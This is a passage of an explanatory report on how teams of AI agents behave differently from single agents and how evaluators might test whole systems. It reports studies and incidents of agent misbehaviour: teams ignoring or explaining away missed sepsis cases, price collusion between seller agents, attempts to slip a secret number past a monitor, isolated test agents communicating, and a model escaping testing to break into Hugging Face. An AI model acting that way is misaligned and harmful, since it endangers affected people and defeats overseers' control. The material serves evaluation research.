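where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and β is what the researchers call the majority force. If 60 agents out of 100 hold the first option, *m* is 0.2. With β at 0.5, the next agent picks that option about 55% of the time, so the majority melts away. With β at 1 the figure is about 60%, so the lead barely moves, and with β at 3 it is 77%, so the lead grows. Complete agreement needs a force of roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

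Most models followed the majority less strongly as the list of other agents grew longer, so each had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. According to Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, this size was around 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

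As in the naming game, the measured response of single agents to different majorities predicts what the group will do. De Marzo told Öz that every model followed the same law and only one number changed between them, but in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo fitted the law poorly and sometimes went against a small majority.

Larger populations in the naming game were more certain to settle on a particular word, while larger groups in this experiment found it harder to agree at all. An agent in the naming game meets one partner at a time, however big the population is, while an agent in this experiment has to read everyone's choice. Evaluators can't assume that size has the same effect on different kinds of interaction.

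More capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups, so today's models may be able to do so in groups of many thousands. The relationship is loose, however, since GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo but could reach agreement only in much smaller groups. De Marzo also warned that individually well-behaved agents could conform to each other and settle into a harmful consensus. That is plausible, but the experiment measured only the tendency to conform, because it had no right answer and no consequences.

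### When nobody in the team is responsible

Several studies have compared teams with single agents to find out whether harmless agents can form a harmful team. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers. The study used five Anthropic models, and all the agents on a team ran on the same model. Most combinations of model and set-up were run about 30 times.

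In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the safety goal meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases in the test data, which required an average of at least $1,445 per patient at the given costs, so the agents could not meet both goals. In the other job, they built a program that recommends 50 news articles. The most popular articles were mostly misinformation, so the agents had to trade accuracy against views.

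The table shows the difference between the team's safety score and the single agent's, in percentage points. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −12 to −17 |

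Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. Neither its single-agent score nor a test of its teams on one job would have predicted how its teams would behave on the other.

The goals conflicted, so the teams were not worse on all of them. A program that missed more sepsis cases also saved money. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as the standard because they think its choice reflects how a fully informed and well-meaning decision-maker would balance the goals. This leaves open why nine copies of the same agent balanced them differently.

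The researchers attribute this to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of bystanders, who may be less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each programmer agent built its own part, and often no agent ran the finished program on real data. When agents did notice that the program would miss patients, they were more likely than a single agent to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else.

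The researchers tested the explanation by comparing runs statistically. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. The difference fell to 4 points after allowing for whether anyone had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it, so those behaviours account for 84% of the gap. They may not have caused it, because a team that tries to fix a problem may also be more careful in other ways. The model that labelled the behaviours also had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. On the news job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

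Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review each other's work didn't close the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Giving one programmer responsibility for overall safety, with permission to change anyone's code, raised the average sepsis score by 26 points. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15, apparently by making agents more cautious in their own parts, since they did not test more. Combining the two raised it by 32 points and was the most dependable remedy on both jobs, though Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent on the news job.

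The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some of them for ethically dubious clients. Teams of Opus 4.1 agents clearly scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but the gaps were smaller for most newer models. Having an independent ethics lead closed the gap for Opus 4.1. The study tested only Anthropic models, so the results may not apply to other developers' models.

### Agents that share a resource

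The agents on those teams were meant to share a goal. When agents share only a resource, the group can do badly even if each one makes a sensible choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes nine agents that each sent a job to service A or service B. The agents had identical prompts and couldn't see each other's choices, so they couldn't deliberately split up. The reported results imply that A can complete six jobs and B two. If the agents learn that A has started working again, each has a good reason to choose it, but if all nine do, the group completes six jobs instead of the possible eight. Agents that knew the capacities and independently chose A 81% of the time would complete an average of 7.29 jobs.

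*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested a more realistic version in which each agent serves a different person. It compared these teams with a single agent that serves everyone, called the coordinator, in 77 scenarios. In some, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers competed to get their changes into a software release, or patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. In the others, groups ordered food or booked a trip together. The table gives the average result as a percentage of the best possible one, except for the clinic, where it gives the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without another patient losing out.

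| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, one person asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. A coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as a team did.

The teams in the table could exchange messages. In the computing task, teams without messages did far worse, with Opus 5 teams reaching only 7%. But in the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without messages (81% against 70% in comparable runs), because agents could already share information through patients' notes and the calendar.

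The causes also differed between settings. In the computing task, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Adding a team leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first let teams of four and eight beat the coordinator, but not teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the person's request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived before the agent ordered only 47% to 67% of the time.

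Besides being a single agent, the coordinator had the advantage of reading everyone's request. Comparing it with the team shows what the group loses by acting through separate agents, but people who don't want to share their plans or budgets may not be able to use a coordinator. The coordinator's score also doesn't predict the team's, since the gap between them ranged from 9 to 34 points in the table alone.

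### Collusion, deference and silence

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, looked for 15 kinds of group failure. They presented it at the machine learning conference ICML 2026 as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Most of the experiments used older models such as GPT-4o, and many had only three to ten runs per condition.

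In one, three agents acted as sellers with costs of 10 per item. They set prices for ten rounds, and the seller with the lowest price made the sale. Competition should have pushed prices down towards cost. Nobody mentioned collusion to the agents, but prices rose or stayed high in 4 of 15 runs. Three of those four runs were among the five in which the agents had been given patient, long-term personalities.

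In a medical example, five agents handled a case in turn. One proposed the treatment that guidelines recommend, and the next, playing a biased senior doctor, proposed a worse one. The final plan was correct in all ten runs when the later agents' prompts omitted the doctor's status, and wrong in all ten when the prompts described the doctor as highly experienced. Not every risk appeared, as agents that tried to pass a secret number past a monitor failed in all ten runs.

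Only one of these risks had a direct single-agent comparison. The model working alone always asked what the user meant when a request was ambiguous, such as a trip to a town that shares its name with others. In a pipeline where one agent interpreted the request and others carried it out, the agents never asked, so a test of the model alone would have wrongly predicted the pipeline's behavior. Each condition had only three runs, and the pipeline agents also had narrower roles, which may explain the difference better than the presence of other agents does.

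Huang and colleagues conclude that safeguards on individual agents can't prevent such risks by themselves. Their main evidence is that instructions to behave well often failed. For example, five agents sharing a server still asked for too much computing power even when their prompts put the common limit first. This is a fair criticism of prompts, but the study didn't test training the models differently, which is also a safeguard on individual agents.

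Agents can also form a group when evaluators did not intend them to. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) recounts that during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents meant to be tested separately communicated with each other and achieved things together that they could not alone.

### Whether better single-agent tests would be enough

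A defender of single-agent tests can reply that many of these failures are weaknesses of individual agents that the tests were too narrow to find. In the medical case, for example, an evaluator could give one agent the patient's file, the correct plan and an experienced doctor's wrong plan, and see which plan it chooses. The agent would probably defer to the doctor even with no other agents present. An evaluator could also test how a single seller reacts to high prices by giving it a written record of its competitors' prices.

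The clinic offers better evidence because the researchers changed the individual agents and measured the effect on the group. They told each agent not to offer urgent patients alternatives in place of a same-day visit, to act on information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The success rate of Opus 5 teams rose from 71% to 95%, and that of Sonnet 5 teams from 65% to 92%. Both new rates were higher than the coordinator's, although the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions. When patients gave their details over several calls, the agent handling the case already had all the relevant facts for 57% of the patients that Opus 5 teams failed, so lack of information was often not the problem.

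But a coordinator using the same model, without the extra instructions, booked more of those patients. The weakness appeared mainly when an agent acted for one caller among many, so a single-agent test would have had to put the agent in that position to detect it. The same is true of the sepsis teams, where an evaluator could ask an agent to write one part of a program, show it that the whole program will miss patients, and see whether it reports the problem.

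Other failures are harder to blame on individuals. In the group orders, an agent can't respect a request that it hasn't received yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the same model was rerun without the block. In the example with two services, no single agent's choice of A was wrong, and in the voting cycle each agent's ranking was reasonable. Kim and colleagues' estimates of error amplification suggest that how far one member's mistakes spread also depends on whether a coordinator checks the work.

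Diffusion of responsibility falls in between. A programmer that ignores a danger it has seen has arguably failed individually, but one that never ran the whole program may only have done what the manager asked. Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task is often desirable, since agents that freely change other people's work can also be dangerous. A single-agent test that penalised this restraint could therefore make models worse in other settings. The remedy that worked was to give one member of the group a different job, without changing the model.

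Now that researchers have described the failures in these studies, better single-agent tests would probably catch many of them, but it would have been much harder to think of the right tests beforehand. In the naming game, Flint and colleagues could list every situation an agent might face and measure its response to each. In a team of programmers, however, an agent's situation depends on what eight other agents have just written, and the most practical way to find out what they will write is to run the team.

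## What evaluators test now, and how a whole system can be tested

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explicitly requires its evaluators to run a team of agents before it releases a model. Both publish a safety framework, a document in which a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous, sets thresholds for them and explains what it will do if a model crosses one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework.

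### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to requiring a test of more than the model. Testers try to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker could, using the model's most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". Because scaffolds keep improving, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and repeats its evaluations as needed.

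The framework also applies to any "agentic system" that substantially extends what AI can do, even if OpenAI uses it only internally. A team of agents could qualify, but the rules on testing don't mention teams, so testing one agent in a good scaffold would apparently satisfy them. Tests with people are optional, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, can ask for them when it wants more evidence than the automated tests provide.

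These rules may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, after an unreleased model undergoing testing broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that Astra might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and by September it had concluded that Astra did meet it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The finding therefore applies to a model with tools, though not to a team.

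Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, gives evaluators much more freedom, since it doesn't prescribe a scaffold, a test of several agents or a trial with users. Anthropic thinks it is too early to specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. Every three to six months, it also publishes a Risk Report, which must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

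With this freedom, evaluators may test too little without noticing. An October 2024 review, included in Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques such as best-of-N, which means taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic's earlier policy had envisaged predicting whether a model was far enough below a threshold to allow for a sixfold increase in scale, but the company admitted that it could not do so confidently with its methods. More recently, in the system cards (reports that accompany a release) for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it warned that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and more subjective.

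Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines its capability levels for "frontier AI models". The company's description of its risk assessments (Google DeepMind, 2025) also centres on model capabilities.

European law also starts from the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its obligations under California law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk", as the EU's AI Act calls them, and repeats the rule that test results are a lower bound. OpenAI makes a partial exception for harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway public opinion. It thinks developers can often address this better by monitoring use after release than by testing the model beforehand. This seems sensible, because such a campaign depends on many accounts and a real audience, which a test of one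 model doesn't include.

The UK's AI Security Institute runs agents in its own scaffold and states the token budget with the result, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These cybersecurity results are for single agents, and the institute doesn't attach a release threshold to them.

Evaluators can't fill the gap with a standard safety benchmark either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and treats risks from several agents interacting as one of ten categories. Li, Fung and colleagues also ran twelve models on four benchmarks from other categories to compare how the benchmarks ranked them. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is no better than chance. If single agents can look safe on one benchmark and unsafe on another, a team's safety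 score will probably also depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

### Thresholds that describe more than a model

The thresholds themselves are broader than the tests. Several of them describe people using a model, or even a whole company.

| Threshold | What has to reach it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: cybersecurity, Critical | A model with tools |
| OpenAI: biology and chemistry, High | A novice with help from the model |
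| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | OpenAI's researchers, as if each had a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | A superhuman research agent, or AI that lets developers make a generation's progress in a fifth of the time |
| Anthropic: new biological or chemical weapons | A well-funded team using the model |
| Anthropic: automated research | Models that could replace all its research staff, or AI progress at twice its earlier pace |

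One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether its models could do the work of its entire research staff for no more than five times what the staff costs. No single agent could do that much work, so a test of one agent can't show directly whether the models have reached the threshold. An evaluator would need to know how well hundreds or thousands of agents work together and what they cost to run.

The thresholds for the pace of progress would capture the effect of teamwork, because they measure the outcome however the agents are organised. But they may capture it too late, since OpenAI's version requires the faster pace to last for several months and the company could confirm it only afterwards. OpenAI therefore also has an early warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but a well-organised group of less capable agents could speed up research just as much without triggering it.

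### How to test an assembled system

Suppose a developer wants to sell a product in which eight agents search a customer's software for security flaws. Before release, an evaluator has to find out what the agents can do together.

The evaluator should first write down what the system includes: the version of the model, the number of agents, their prompts, tools and memory, who can message whom, and what people are allowed to do. In the Navier–Stokes project, OpenAI's staff carried ideas from one group of agents to another, so they were part of the system. The evaluator also has to make sure the system stays as described during the test. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI meant to test separately communicated with each other, and a score from such a test would measure them as a group rather than individually.

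Next, the evaluator sets the same total budget of tokens, tool calls and hours for every system in the comparison. The evaluator also records what each system uses, because Tran and Kiela's experiment showed that a team can use far more than a single agent under the same nominal limit. Human time needs its own limit. Repeating the test at, for example, 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens helps show whether the score has levelled off.

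The evaluator can then compare the team with all three baselines, each of which is easy to get wrong:

- **Best member:** the evaluator should pick the best member on separate tasks. If eight agents each have a 50% chance on each of 100 tasks, the luckiest will typically solve about 57. A team that solved 55 would seem to fall short of its best member, although none of its members is really better than 50.
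- **Any member:** the members should get as many solo attempts as the team's procedure gives them, not just one each.
- **Equal budget:** a single agent should try both one long attempt and several short ones, and the evaluator should report whichever works better.

Evaluators should also separately vary the model and the way the agents are organised. If a developer upgrades the model and adds a coordinator in the same release, they can't tell from a higher score which change was responsible. Evaluators should run each model in each arrangement, including one where the agents work in parallel but can't exchange messages.

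Evaluators should also vary the group size, for example by testing 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents. They can keep the total budget constant, which shows whether it is better to divide the work, or keep the budget per agent constant, which shows what a customer or an attacker could get by paying for more agents. Testing only the smallest and largest groups could miss an abrupt change in behaviour at some size in between.

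Each test needs many runs. Each run of the team counts as one observation because the eight agents influence each other, so their actions aren't independent evidence. If a team does something dangerous in 5% of its runs, an evaluator who watches ten runs will miss it 60% of the time. After *n* runs without an incident, the 95% upper confidence limit on the incident rate is roughly 3/*n*, so an evaluator needs about 300 such runs to conclude that the rate is below 1%.

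Finally, the evaluator should log every message, tool call and shared file, along with the cost. With these logs, the evaluator can catch cheating, see whether a solution came from one agent or several, and check whether any agent ran the finished program. In the sepsis experiment, often no agent did. To test whether a message mattered, the evaluator can repeatedly restart the run from just before it, leave it out, and see how often the team still succeeds.

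### A worked example with two models

Suppose an evaluator tests a weak model and a strong one, each as a single agent and as a team of eight copies. The single agent gets the same total budget as the team, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

| | One agent | Team | Gain from the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Strong model | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Gain from the better model | 30 | 17 | −13 |

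The number in the corner is the interaction, which measures how much the benefit of a team depends on the model:

(62 − 60) − (45 − 30) = −13

If the benefit were the same for both models, the interaction would be zero and the strong team would score 75. Here the team helps the weak model much more than the strong one.

How these results affect a release depends on the score at which a system becomes dangerous. Suppose the developer requires extra safeguards for any system scoring above 40. The weak model passes alone but fails as a team, so if evaluators had tested only one agent, the developer would have released the model without those safeguards. The developer could sell the single agent without the team feature, but this works only if customers can't connect several agents themselves. If they can, or if the developer publishes the weights, the team's score of 45 is the relevant one.

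Now suppose the limit is 70. The strong model scores below it both alone and in a team. But an evaluator who had tested the strong model only alone, and added the 15 points that the weak model gained from a team, would have predicted 75 and delayed the release unnecessarily. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An evaluator who assumed that the weak model would also gain only 2 points would have predicted a team score of 32, well under the limit of 40, when the team actually scored 45.

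With a limit of 61, the test is inconclusive. If each system attempts 200 tasks once, the strong team's gain of 2 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the team may be no better than the single agent. The weak team's gain of 15 points is clearly more than chance, but the interaction of −13 points is borderline, with a margin of about 13. Reducing the margin on the strong team's gain to 2 points would take roughly 4,600 tasks. Comparing the systems task by task on the same problems usually reduces that number, but seldom enough to make a 2-point gain easy to detect.

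The interaction may also come from the test instead of the models. Suppose flaws make 35% of the tasks impossible to solve. The highest possible score is then 65, so the weak team gained 15 of the 35 points available and the strong team gained 2 of 5. Both closed about 40% of the gap. An evaluator who concluded that strong models don't benefit from teamwork could be badly wrong about harder tasks, so it is worth adding harder tasks to the test before drawing that conclusion.

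### The collaboration gain

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a single number for what a team adds. They call it the collaboration gain:

Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the team's performance, and Φ_S is the equal-budget baseline, the best result a single agent can achieve. A Γ above 1 suggests that the agents gain from working together, while a Γ of 1 or less means that any improvement came from extra resources. In the worked example, Γ is 45/30 = 1.5 for the weak model and 62/60 = 1.03 for the strong one.

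The evaluator chooses how to measure performance and resources, since accuracy may matter most in one task and speed in another. To find out which features of a team help, Fan and colleagues suggest changing one feature, such as who reports to whom, and checking whether performance improves. If it does, the researcher calculates Γ and credits the feature only if Γ is reliably above 1.

Φ_S is the least reliable part of the collaboration gain, because nobody knows the best result a single agent could achieve. If a better prompt raised the weak model's solo score from 30 to 40, Γ would fall from 1.5 to 1.13 even though the team had not changed. Evaluators who put little effort into the single agent will therefore overestimate the value of collaboration.

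The method can also lead a developer to credit the wrong feature. Suppose a team scores 52 and a single agent scores 40, so Γ is 1.3. The developer then doubles both the number of agents and the budget. The team now scores 55, but a single agent with the doubled budget scores 50, so Γ falls to 1.1. The extra agents pass both checks because the team's score rose and Γ is still above 1. Yet the single agent gained 10 points from the extra budget, while the team gained only 3. Comparing Γ before and after the change would reveal this.

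A ratio can also mislead on its own. A team that raises the success rate from 90% to 95% has a Γ of only 1.06, although it halves the number of failures. Fan and colleagues chose a ratio for its simplicity and accept that other formulas may work better. Γ can't replace the scores in a release decision, because the weak team in the example has by far the higher Γ, but the strong team is more capable and could do more harm.

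### Too many combinations and too little money

The main practical objection is that nobody can test every team. Five models, four arrangements, five group sizes and three budgets make 300 combinations. Testing each combination five times on each of 200 tasks would take 300,000 runs, without varying the prompts or mixing models.

Engineers with similar problems test a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations. Seven yes-or-no choices give 128 possible team designs, but testing 16 of them is enough to estimate the average effect of each choice. However, 16 designs can't separate all the interactions between pairs of choices, and that kind of interaction was the main finding in the worked example.

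A safety evaluator can use the cheap tests to narrow the field, then spend most of the budget on the designs that look most dangerous. This would extend OpenAI's rule about scaffolds to teams, so that evaluators test the best design available now rather than every design. Fan and colleagues propose a catalogue of design features that could help evaluators notice gaps in their search. It separates what a designer sets in advance, such as the team's structure, from what happens during a run, such as how much new information the messages contain. As with scaffolds, the result would be only a lower bound on capability, and no known test provides an upper bound.

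Large runs are also expensive. If the Navier–Stokes work cost about $6.5 million, as Willison's calculation implies, running three arrangements of that size five times each would cost nearly $100 million. An evaluator can save money by starting with small groups and paying for larger ones only if the score keeps rising. Developers could also collect evidence from large runs they are already making, for instance by blocking messages between some of the agents.

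Developers may be willing to use more computation than the objection assumes. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for its most capable training runs, and OpenAI made it mandatory. However, it did so after a model had escaped from a test.

Evaluators have no good way to test for abilities that appear only in the largest runs. One success shows that a system can do something, but after a single failed run, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of success is still 95%. When each run costs millions of dollars, evaluators won't be able to repeat it often enough to rule out a dangerous ability.

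### Groups nobody can test in full

Evaluators who can only test small groups have to predict how larger ones will perform. They can check their method by predicting the score of the largest group they can test from the scores of smaller groups, then comparing the prediction with the actual result. Suppose teams of 1, 2, 4 and 8 agents score 30, 36, 41 and 45. The gains from each doubling are 6, 5 and 4 points, so a team of 16 should score about 48. A score close to that would make a prediction for 32 agents more credible, while a score of 60 would show that the trend is unreliable.

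Even a successful prediction can't rule out a sudden change at some larger group size. A developer can therefore treat the largest group tested as an operating limit. If it has tested teams of up to 100 agents, it can set its servers to run no more than 100 on one task until someone tests a larger team. Users could get around the limit by opening several accounts, and the limit offers no protection once the model's weights are public.

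The most difficult objection concerns groups that no developer controls. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) address it in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework they wrote at the Gradient Institute, a research organisation, for the Australian government. They sort systems by how much governance the agents share, because this determines who can act when something goes wrong.

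Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as when an insurer runs a team of agents that processes its claims. The insurer can test the whole system with the design described above, and it has little reason not to.

Under federated governance, several organisations put their agents into a shared environment, such as a marketplace, with agreed rules. No member can test the whole system alone, but the operator could require a joint trial before admitting a new agent. Members might object to showing competitors how their agents work, or submit a version that behaves better than the one they plan to use. The operator could reduce this kind of substitution by repeating the trial, unannounced, with the agents already in use.

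In open environments, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority governing them. Nobody can test such a population before release, because it exists only once many firms have released their agents. A developer can place its own agent in a simulated population, but it has to guess what the other agents will be like, and the guess will go out of date as other firms change their agents. Monitoring after release can show what happens, but each firm sees only its own side of each exchange, so someone would have to combine the records. The failures that Reid and colleagues say to watch for include abilities that no single agent has and that nobody authorised. They also count multi-agent evaluation among the missing tools that their proposed controls depend on, and acknowledge that no one is currently responsible for some risks.
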